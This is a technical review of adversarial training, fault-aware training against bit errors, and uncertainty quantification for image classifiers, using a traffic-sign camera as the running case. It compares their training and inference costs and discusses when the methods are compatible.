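# Combining adversarial training, fault-aware training and uncertainty quantification: computational cost and compatibility

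## What do the three methods do, and when are they compatible?

A neural network classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to map an input, such as an image, to a probability for each of several labels. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. A network that does well on ordinary test images can still fail when someone tampers with the input, when the memory holding the weights develops errors, or when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have mostly treated these failures separately. Adversarial training addresses tampered inputs, and fault-aware training addresses hardware errors. Uncertainty quantification gives each prediction a measure of how far a user can trust it.

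A car camera that classifies traffic signs with a small network on a low-power chip can face three problems. Somebody might stick black and white patches on a stop sign. Bouniot's (2026) lecture slides *Robust Machine Learning*, from the Technical University of Munich, show a real stop sign altered this way, which deep learning models mistook for a 45 mph speed limit. A bit in a stored weight might also flip from 0 to 1 while the chip runs at reduced voltage to save power. Finally, the car might reach a roadworks sign that is half covered in snow and of a type missing from the training set. The manufacturer would like one network that copes with all three problems.

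### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

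Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. It often allows each pixel to change by at most ε, for instance 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximisation searches for the change in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

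Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it with a series of small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. If this takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 120, ε is 8, α is 2, and the search starts from a randomly chosen value of 125. If the gradient is positive at both of the first two steps, the first takes the pixel to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary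 training.

After the last step, training updates the network's weights on the changed images, then computes perturbations for the next batch against the new weights. According to Bouniot, training instead on a fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start does not give a robust model. Taking one large step instead of several small ones can also fail. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger ε, networks trained this way fitted the narrow family of one-step examples and had no resistance to PGD. TRADES, a widely used variant, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation.

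The usual scores are clean accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and robust accuracy, measured under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ε of 8. These figures are a historical baseline, but the loss of nearly eight points of clean accuracy still matters, as does the dependence of robust accuracy on the attack. The same adversarially trained network scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 56.1% against a single step, so a robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless unless the attack is stated.

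Adversarial training over a set S that allows only tiny changes to each pixel may not protect the sign classifier from the patches on the stop sign. The patches change a few pixels by a lot, so they fall outside S, and a low loss over S guarantees nothing about images outside it. The small chip is also a problem because it limits the network's capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every input, although the same networks could learn the task by ordinary training.

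### Fault-aware training

Flipping a single bit in a network's weights can sharply reduce its accuracy, although networks were long thought to tolerate such damage rather well. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested this by flipping bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. In most of the models, between 40% and 50% of the parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped alone, reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. The worst single flips reduced it by over 90% (in most of the models according to the abstract, in all 19 according to the introduction).

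The cause is the number format. These networks stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the digits. A weight of 0.25 is 1.0 × 2⁻². Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 2¹²⁶, roughly 8.5 × 10³⁷, which makes the output of that one connection far larger than everything else in the layer. In the five models where Hong and colleagues compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm, because a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent only shrinks a weight that is already small.

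One of their experiments resembles the running case. They built a traffic-sign classifier from the first ten layers of a public network, froze those layers and trained only a new final layer. All the vulnerable parameters they found in the frozen layers were also vulnerable in the sign classifier, so an attacker could find the weak points by studying the public model. The attacker would not need physical access to the chip, because Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory, works from software.

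Storing weights at low precision removes the astronomical values. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hong and colleagues saw the share of vulnerable parameters fall from about 50% to 1–2% with quantised or binary weights. Quantisation means rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced levels and storing the level as an integer. With 8 bits and a range from −q to q, the spacing is Δ = q/127. Take q = 1.27, so that Δ = 0.01. A weight of 0.25 becomes the integer 25, in binary 00011001. The damage from one flip then depends on where it lands:

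| Bit flipped | Integer after the flip | Weight after the flip | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Fourth from the bottom | 17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Second from the top | 89 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Top (sign bit) | −103 | −1.03 | 1.28 |

Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 times as much as flipping the lowest bit, and it turns a small positive weight into a large negative one. But the error cannot exceed about half the range, whereas the floating-point error was practically unlimited.

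A network can then tolerate single flips, but low-voltage chips produce many. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studies accelerators that run their memory below its rated voltage. The bit error rate, the fraction of stored bits that flip, rises exponentially as the voltage drops. A network that tolerates a rate of 1% would save roughly 30% of memory energy. Ordinary error-correcting codes work poorly at that rate because they cannot repair two flips in the same 64-bit word, and 13.5% of words would have two or more.

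Their remedy, random bit error training, puts the errors into the training loop. Let Q(w) be the quantised weights and M a random mask of the same number of bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. The operation ⊕ flips every bit of Q(w) where the mask holds a 1. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\tilde{w}),y) + L(f(x;w),y)\big], \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{-1}\big(Q(w)\oplus M\big)$$

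where f is the network and Q⁻¹ turns integers back into weights. Their CIFAR-10 network has 5.5 million weights, so at 8 bits and p = 1% each mask flips about 440,000 bits. A training step runs one forward and backward computation with intact weights and another with damaged weights, adds the gradients, and applies the update to a full-precision copy that never suffers errors. The intact half of the loss protects clean accuracy. Injection starts only once the ordinary loss has fallen below a set level, since errors from the very beginning can stop the network from learning at all.

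Unlike adversarial training, fault-aware training averages over random masks instead of searching for a worst case, because voltage noise does not target particular bits. Stutz and colleagues also give a version with an inner maximization for an attacker who chooses the bits. Sampling new masks during training matters, just as generating new adversarial examples does in adversarial training. A network trained on one fixed error pattern at a bit error rate of 2.5% had a test error of 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate.

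Stutz and colleagues pair the training with weight clipping, which confines every weight to a narrow interval such as −0.1 to 0.1. Clipping leaves the relative error unchanged, because the quantisation range shrinks along with the weights. They attribute its benefit to redundancy instead. The loss rewards confident predictions, and a network with no large weights can reach high confidence only by using many small ones. They tested this by rewarding confidence less during training. At a 1% bit error rate, and with a slightly looser clip of 0.15, test error rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, consistent with their explanation.

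Papers in this area measure test error after bit errors, averaged over many random patterns (50 in this case). On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights and a 1% bit error rate, Stutz and colleagues report a test error of 32.05% with a carefully chosen quantisation scheme alone, 8.93% with clipping at 0.1 added, and 7.41% with random bit error training added as well. Together, these additions greatly reduce error under faults and raise error on undamaged weights only slightly, from 4.32% to 4.90%. Clipping provides most of the benefit at this bit error rate. Random bit error training contributes more when faults are denser, reducing test error from 12.22% to 8.65% at a bit error rate of 1.5%.

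### Uncertainty quantification

Neither adversarial training nor fault-aware training enables the car to recognize that the sign in the snow is unlike any it has seen before. A standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the labels it was trained on, whatever the image shows, and Bouniot notes that modern networks tend to give high confidence to wrong answers as well as right ones. In his slides, he distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, such as a sign too blurred for anyone to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own limits, and more data or a better model can usually reduce it.

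A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The user averages their probabilities and treats disagreement between the networks as a warning. Suppose one network gives a road sign a probability of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "yield", and another gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each. If both networks had given 0.5 for each, the average would be the same but they would agree, which suggests that the image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks; until then, ensembles had been used mainly to raise accuracy. The same paper also tested adversarial training as an optional addition.

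Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar signal from one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The network processes the same image perhaps 20 times with different units switched off, and the spread of the 20 answers is used in place of the disagreement between an ensemble's members. This takes as long as running 20 networks but only needs enough memory for one.

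Split conformal prediction works on top of any classifier and outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It needs labelled calibration images that were not used to train the network. Each calibration image gets a score of 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label. With n calibration images and a tolerated miss rate of a, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−a)⌉-th smallest score (the brackets mean rounding up).

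For example, if nine images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, and a is 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. A new image's set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. A clear photograph with 0.97 for "stop" gets the set {stop}, while a murky one with 0.48 for "stop" and 0.41 for "no entry" gets both labels. An image with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for three labels gets an empty set, which is a valid output with this score.

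Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 80% of the time, however inaccurate the network is. The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each image or each type of sign, and only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. That condition fails for the sign in the snow. If the sign belongs to none of the network's classes, no set can contain the true label. Of the three techniques, conformal prediction gives the strongest guarantee, but only for conditions like those in the calibration images.

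Several scores are in use because they measure different virtues. Conformal methods have coverage, how often the set contains the true label, and set size; a method that always returned every label would have perfect coverage and no use. For probabilities the usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

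$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 200 of 1,000 images fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and the network gets 160 of them right, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the calibration error. Confidences can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.8 to every image has zero calibration error, but its confidences can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, reflects both calibration and this separation.

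### What counts as compatible

Two methods are compatible if each, in the combined model, keeps the gain it gave alone, within a stated tolerance. They conflict if combining them removes a substantial part of the gain of at least one. In practice this means training a network with each method separately and another with both, then comparing them on both scores. (A formula for the interaction also brings in the network with neither.)

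Published tests of compatibility differ on whether a loss of clean accuracy counts as a conflict. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, studied how methods for proving ownership of a model interact with adversarial training and with privacy-preserving training. They declare a conflict if any protection loses more than its threshold, which is 10 percentage points for robust accuracy, or if clean accuracy falls by more than 10 points. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, judge a combination only by whether the protections remain effective. If a combination preserved all of a sign classifier's robustness but lowered its accuracy on ordinary signs by 15 points, it would fail the 2022 test and pass the 2024 one.

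Duddu and colleagues also describe how defences can conflict. One defence may depend on a weakness that the other removes, as when adversarial training suppresses a hidden trigger that an owner put in a model to mark it. Or a defence applied later may overwrite the changes made by an earlier one. Somebody who trained the sign classifier adversarially and then fine-tuned it with bit errors, on clean images only, would risk overwriting the adversarial training.

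Even the stricter rule can accept a large loss of clean accuracy, because Szyller and Asokan measure the loss against models that already carry one protection. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% accuracy, so a combination could fall to 78% and pass, although the unprotected network had 95.2%. Their framework also assumes that no combination beats a single method on that method's own score, which rules out by definition the possibility that two methods strengthen each other.

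A tolerance makes sense only as a fraction of the gain it is meant to protect. A fixed allowance of 10 points is far too large for small gains. In the results of Stutz and colleagues, random bit error training improved on clipping by about 1.5 points at a 1% error rate. A second method could erase that entire improvement and the pair would still count as compatible. The tolerance also cannot be too small, because retraining alone changes the results. Duddu and colleagues combined adversarial training with a technique for explaining predictions, which does not alter the network. Robust accuracy on a clothing dataset was 79.00% for the combination and 76.59% for adversarial training alone. The explanations cannot have caused that difference, which most likely came from variation between training runs.

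Compatibility involves three separate questions: whether each protection still works, whether clean accuracy is maintained, and whether the computing and memory requirements are acceptable. A combination can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a deep ensemble of five adversarially trained sign classifiers might preserve robust accuracy, improve clean accuracy and give sensible warnings in the snow. But at 5.5 million 8-bit weights per network, it would need 27.5 megabytes for weights instead of 5.5, and if the chip cannot hold that much, the manufacturer cannot use the ensemble.

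## How much more training does a combination need?

The computation needed for training depends mostly on the number of passes per batch of images, where a pass is one forward and one backward computation through the network. Ordinary training takes one pass. Adversarial training with K attack steps takes K+1, one for each step's gradient and one for the weight update. Random bit error training takes two, one with intact weights and one with damaged weights. A deep ensemble of M networks multiplies the total by M because each network is trained separately.

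### How well the counts match measured times

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the K+1 rule, but its own timings fall somewhat below it. On CIFAR-10, a wide network took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, or 6.9 times as long instead of 8. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training with two attack steps and 6.4 times as long with seven. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a ten-step iteration at 9 times the computation of an ordinary one, instead of 11.

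The gap probably arises because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. A backward computation has two halves, each taking about as much computation as the forward one. The first half carries the error signal back towards the image, and the second calculates how to change the weights. An attack step needs the forward computation and only the first half of the backward one, so it takes about two thirds of a pass, and ten steps take 6.7 passes. Bartoldson and colleagues use TRADES, which updates the weights on both clean and attacked images (2 passes) and needs a forward computation on the clean image to give the attack its target (a third of a pass). The total is 9 passes. K+1 is therefore a slight overestimate, but convenient for budgeting.

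For fault-aware training, the algorithm of Stutz and colleagues needs two passes per batch, or one early in training, before error injection begins. This count excludes drawing the random errors. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights needs 44 million random numbers per batch, but generating them is usually little work compared with the passes. If an attacker chooses the bits, the amount of computation is closer to that of adversarial training, because searching for damaging flips over T gradient steps brings the total to T+2 passes.

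### When costs add and when they multiply

Suppose the manufacturer of the traffic-sign camera uses ten attack steps and wants an ensemble of five. The cost depends heavily on where the simulated faults enter the training loop:

| Training scheme | Passes per batch, one network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 |
| Fault-aware | 2 | 10 |
| Adversarial, ten steps | 11 | 55 |
| Adversarial, with one faulty pass added to the update | 12 | 60 |
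| Adversarial, with every attack step and the update averaged over four faulty copies | 44 | 220 |
| Adversarial, then fault-aware fine-tuning for a tenth as many epochs | 11.2 | 56 |

In the 12-pass scheme, PGD builds the attacked image using intact weights. The network then trains on that image twice, once with intact weights and once with damaged ones. Because the attack doesn't use the faulty copies, their passes are simply added, and K attack steps with F faulty copies take K+1+F passes. In the 44-pass scheme, every attack step averages gradients from four damaged copies of the network, so the passes multiply to F(K+1). Using four copies only at the update would take 15 passes.

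The scheme that needs more computation trains against an attacker who knows that some weights will be faulty but not which ones. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign is unlikely to know which bits have failed in a passing car, so it makes sense to try the 12-pass scheme first. Published methods mostly avoid full nesting too. Adversarial weight perturbation adds a weight attack to each adversarial update, and RESQ tunes for attacks and faults in successive stages.

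Attacking the ensemble as a whole doesn't reduce the computation, because every step of an attack on the average prediction has to run all five members. Ten steps and an update still take 55 passes. Running some of the work in parallel does shorten the elapsed time. Five machines can train five members at once, and four machines can process four faulty copies, but attack steps have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training. At that rate, 12 passes would take about six and a half days on one machine, and 60 would take a month. Five machines could train the ensemble in six and a half days with the same total computation.

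### Single-step and "free" adversarial training

Attack steps account for most of the computation in the 12-pass scheme, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use fewer of them. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one step can be enough if the search starts from a random point within the permitted range. Each batch then takes two passes. The backpropagation counts in *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) are in line with this, at 20 million for a single-step method and 80 million for seven-step PGD.

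"Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses the same backward pass to update the weights and the image. Each pass gives the image only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and carries the perturbation forward. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. The method therefore saves computation through the shorter schedule as well as the shared gradient. In the comparison in *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, "free" training with eight replays needed as many backpropagations as seven-step PGD.

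Wong and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using the same accelerated training recipe, and tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack at ε of 8 with ten random restarts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| "Free", eight replays | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Single step of size 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
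| Single step of size 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |

Single-step training took less than a fifth of the time of PGD training and lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points, which is acceptable for many purposes. Much of the better-known reduction in robust training time that the paper reports, from 80 hours to 6 minutes, came from other changes. A faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, together with a different network, had already cut seven-step PGD training from about 83 hours to 69 minutes.

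The last row of the table is an example of catastrophic overfitting, probably the same failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in one-step training. With a step size of 16, the single step always lands on the edge of the permitted range, and the network learns to resist only images of that kind. The failure doesn't show in clean accuracy, which was higher for this network than for the other three. Starting the search from the unmodified image instead of a random point led to the same collapse. Stopping the step-16 run early gave 40.38% robust accuracy but left clean accuracy at 70.93%. Anyone who adds bit errors to a single-step scheme should keep testing against PGD during training, because previously safe settings may no longer be safe.

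"Free" training lost less accuracy in the original experiments by Shafahi and colleagues. With eight replays, their CIFAR-10 network reached 85.96% clean and 46.82% robust accuracy in 785 minutes, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, both accuracies were higher than with PGD. Fewer replays weaken the attack (two gave 33.92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10), and too many reduce clean accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training for the robust models in its experiments.

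A third way to reduce computation is to attack only some of the images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) gives the computation per epoch as pK+1 times that of ordinary training, where p is the share of images attacked and K is the number of attack steps. Attacking a fifth of the images with five steps therefore takes 2 times the computation, compared with 6 times if every image is attacked. The network then trains on far fewer attacked images, and the rest are clean.

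These savings make fault-aware training a larger share of the total compute. Adding one faulty pass to ten-step adversarial training increases compute by 9%. The same pass increases it by half in single-step training, from 2 passes to 3, and doubles it in "free" training if added to every replay. Even so, an ensemble of five single-step networks with a faulty pass needs 15 passes, a quarter of the 60 needed for the ten-step version.

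### Fine-tuning and shared weights

In the first table, adversarial training takes 11 passes per batch, and fine-tuning for a tenth as many epochs at 2 passes per batch adds only 0.2 to that figure. But this version fine-tunes on clean images, which risks overwriting the adversarial training, as described earlier. Keeping ten-step attacks in the fine-tuning stage takes 12 passes per batch for a tenth of the epochs, which brings the total to 12.2, slightly more than training for both from the start. Fine-tuning saves the most computation when an adversarially trained network already exists, since it then adds 1.2 passes per batch, averaged over the original number of epochs, instead of 12.

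Ensemble members can share weights to reduce computation. Suppose five members share the early layers, which account for 80% of the computation, and have separate final layers for the remaining 20%. A pass through all five then takes as much computation as 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 ordinary passes, and ten-step adversarial training of the ensemble takes the equivalent of 19.8 ordinary passes instead of 55. However, sharing layers weakens the reason for using an ensemble, which is that separately trained networks make different mistakes. A bit error in a shared layer affects every member, and so does an image that distorts the shared features. The members may then agree on a wrong answer, making the ensemble's estimated uncertainty low.

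### Retraining for individual chips

The counts so far apply when one training run serves every chip, but some fault-aware methods retrain the network for each chip's defects. Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *eFAT*, study permanent manufacturing faults in the grid of small processors that performs a chip's multiplications. Chips from the same production line have different faulty processors, so each chip needs its own network, and the total amount of training grows in proportion to the number of chips.

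On one consumer GPU, an epoch of retraining took 13.9 seconds for a small network on CIFAR-10 and about 150 minutes for a larger one on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One epoch for each of 1,000 chips would take just under four hours for the small network and 104 days for the larger one. If the retraining also had to include ten-step attacks to preserve adversarial robustness, the larger network would take more than three years.

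It might seem cheaper to merge the fault maps of two chips and retrain once for both. The combined fault rate is

$$P_{AB} = P_A + P_B - P_{A\cap B}$$

where the last term is the share of processors faulty on both chips. Two chips with independent fault rates of 10% give a merged rate of 19%. The retraining needed usually grows exponentially with the fault rate, so one retraining at 19% tends to cost more than two at 10%. Merging pays only if the faults coincide much more often than chance would produce.

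eFAT starts by measuring how many epochs the network needs at several fault rates to reach a chosen accuracy. It then gives each chip only the retraining its own fault rate calls for, and merges two maps only when the measurements predict a saving. Hanif and Shafique tested this on 100 simulated chips with fault rates averaging 10%. More of the resulting networks met the accuracy target, with less retraining, than under a fixed number of epochs for all. Merging random pairs did worse than retraining each chip separately. The initial measurements cost something too, but their cost does not grow with every additional chip. eFAT lowers the price per chip, and the total still rises as production grows.

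Stutz and colleagues avoid the problem for low-voltage memory errors by drawing new random errors throughout training. They tested the resulting networks on error patterns measured on real chips. One network had a test error of 7.58% on a chip with a bit error rate of about 2.75%, and 7.34% on a second chip with a rate of about 1.08%, where the errors clustered along memory columns, unlike the random errors used in training. Networks trained on one fixed pattern fail on other patterns and also perform badly when the voltage changes. One such network, trained without weight clipping at a bit error rate of 2.5%, had a test error of 7.87% at that rate and 14.14% when a higher voltage reduced the rate to 1%, even though the remaining errors were a subset of those it had trained on. A manufacturer using fixed patterns would have to retrain for every chip and every voltage.

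Random training is clearly the better choice for the camera's memory errors. It might not replace chip-specific retraining for dead processors, because Hanif and Shafique study a different kind of fault, at rates several times higher.

### Hessian-aware training

Another way to prepare for weight errors is to make the loss less sensitive to any change in the weights. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a multiple of the Hessian's trace to the ordinary loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal values. A large diagonal value means that the loss curves sharply as the corresponding weight changes.

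A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian with about 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to compute. The trace is easier to estimate. If v is a vector of random +1s and −1s, then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} H v\big]$$

For a Hessian with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, v = (1, 1) gives a trace estimate of 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3. Their average is 5, the correct trace. Each estimate requires differentiating the gradient a second time, which makes the method slow.

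Pranto and colleagues measured 36.2 seconds per epoch for ordinary training of an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, and 341.6 seconds with the Hessian penalty, 9.4 times as long. The share of weights in which a single flipped bit could cut accuracy by more than 10% fell from 40.1% to 33.6%. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a larger network and computed the penalty only for its last layer. This increased time per epoch by 19% and reduced the vulnerable share by a similar amount, from 43.4% to 36.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about a point. Computing the penalty for the last four layers took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training.

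Adding the full penalty to the weight update of ten-step adversarial training would raise the number of passes from 11 to about 19.4, while adding the last-layer version would raise it to about 11.2. The full version's extra computation is hard to justify because a third of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network remained vulnerable to a single bit flip. Those weights were also 32-bit floating-point numbers, and quantising such weights already makes them much safer. The last-layer version needs little enough extra computation to be worth adding, and it raised the number of chosen bit flips needed to destroy an ImageNet network's accuracy from 11 to 29.

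### Large models and diminishing returns

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses adversarial training at a larger scale to make robust versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with captions. The smaller version took about 10 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The larger took about six days on four A100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Writing captions for the training images with a separate model took another 480 GPU-hours.

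*Double Visual Defense* (2025) saves computation by starting with small images and weak attacks. Training starts with 112-pixel images and two attack steps, then moves to 224 pixels with three steps and 336 pixels with four. A 112-pixel image has a ninth as many pixels as a 336-pixel one, so a pass in the first stage should take roughly a ninth of the computation of a pass in the last. The robust CLIP model was then used in LLaVA, a system that joins a vision network to a language model to answer questions about images. Training this system took a day and a half on 32 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU-hours, on a cheaper type of card.

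The overhead can be much lower if the attack avoids full passes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one attack step adds about 66% to the computation for fine-tuning. In practice, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA took only 2.5 hours longer on eight A100s. The paper attributes the difference to attack steps that run only the forward pass of the frozen language model. Pass counts from small image classifiers can therefore overstate the overhead for a large model whose weights mostly stay fixed.

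Compute still limits what researchers attempt. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a relatively small set of captioned images for lack of computing resources. These projects train against attacked inputs but don't include hardware faults or an ensemble. Training five separate copies of the larger CLIP model for an ensemble would by itself take 2,880 GPU-hours.

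Spending more on adversarial training also brings less than it does in ordinary training, as Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the relationship with a formula of the kind used for language models. For training images of ideal quality it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

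where L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. Their best CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record was 71%. They estimate that matching human performance, about 90% on such images, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

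A manufacturer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide whether to use five times the computation on an ensemble or on a single larger network. The scaling results suggest that the larger network would gain only modest robustness, so the ensemble's warnings about unfamiliar signs seem a better use of the computation. Balancing network size against the amount of data can reduce the computation in either case. Bartoldson and colleagues matched an earlier record with 20% less computation this way. Saving 20% of the ensemble's 60 passes would free enough computation to train one of its five members.

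### Tuning the settings together

The counts above are for a single training run with settings already chosen. Each method adds its own settings, such as attack strength, the bit error rate used in training and the limit on weight size. With five candidate values for each of these three, trying them one at a time takes 15 runs, while trying every combination takes 125. At 12 passes per batch, the 125 runs take as much computation as 1,500 ordinary training runs, compared with 60 for the final ensemble. Tuning one ensemble member and reusing its settings for the others avoids a further fivefold increase in the search.

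Tuning even one method can require a large search. Pranto and colleagues list five learning rates, five penalty weights, two batch sizes and four settings for the trace estimate, or 200 combinations in total. At their measured speed, 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about eight and a half hours, so running all 200 would occupy one GPU for about 71 days. The settings that use more trace estimates would take longer.

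Tuning one setting at a time is safe only if the best value of each does not depend on the others, and there are signs that it often does. Stutz and colleagues found that the best combination of weight clipping and random bit error training changes with the bit error rate. Their training against deliberately chosen bit flips was very sensitive to the step size and other details of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues had trouble reproducing some of the best adversarial training results exactly, which they took as a sign of sensitivity to small changes in the set-up. A reasonable compromise is to tune each method alone, then try a few values near those settings with the methods combined. Testing whether the methods are compatible takes more runs, because it also requires networks trained with each method separately.

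Rejecting poor candidates early would shorten the search, and to do this, Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, developed a measure for predicting failure under attack. He also reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve adversarial robustness without reducing accuracy. However, low precision can also make a network seem more robust than it is. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that attacks computed with 16-bit numbers are significantly weaker than the same attacks with 32-bit numbers. A search run at 16 bits to save money should therefore finish with a 32-bit attack on the chosen network.

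## How much slower and larger is the combined model in use?

Adversarial training and fault-aware training change the values of a network's weights but not their number. An attack-resistant, fault-tolerant sign classifier therefore runs at the same speed as an unprotected network of the same size. However, the manufacturer may need a larger network for adversarial training to work, which would make every prediction slower. Fault tolerance can reduce energy use by allowing the memory to run at a lower voltage.

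Most uncertainty methods add work every time the camera classifies a sign, and so does randomised smoothing. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority label, which gives a provable bound on how far an attacker must change the image to alter the result. A prediction needs only a forward pass, about a third of the work of a training pass. For a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, the costs are:

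| Network in use | Forward passes per image | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| One network after adversarial and fault-aware training | 1 | 5.5 MB |
| The same, with split conformal prediction | 1 | 5.5 MB |
| The same, with three copies of each weight's top bit | 1 | 6.9 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 samples | 20 | 5.5 MB |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 27.5 MB |
| Randomised smoothing, 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 | 5.5 MB |
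| Ensemble of five, 1,000 noisy copies | 5,000 | 27.5 MB |

### Ensembles, dropout and cheaper substitutes

In the comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty quantification, the amount of computation closely followed the number of passes. Monte Carlo dropout needed 10 times as much computation as a single network, and a deep ensemble needed 4 times as much. BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights with small individual adjustments, also needed 4 times as much, because sharing weights saves memory but each member still needs its own pass. Packed-Ensembles, which fits several thin networks inside one, needed less than 1% more computation than a single network.

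Packed-Ensembles, a lighter version of the deep ensemble, can lose some of its benefit. In one of the library's comparisons, expected calibration error was 14.57% for the deep ensemble, 20.76% for the single network and 23.64% for Packed-Ensembles, although Packed-Ensembles had a lower false-positive rate than the deep ensemble.

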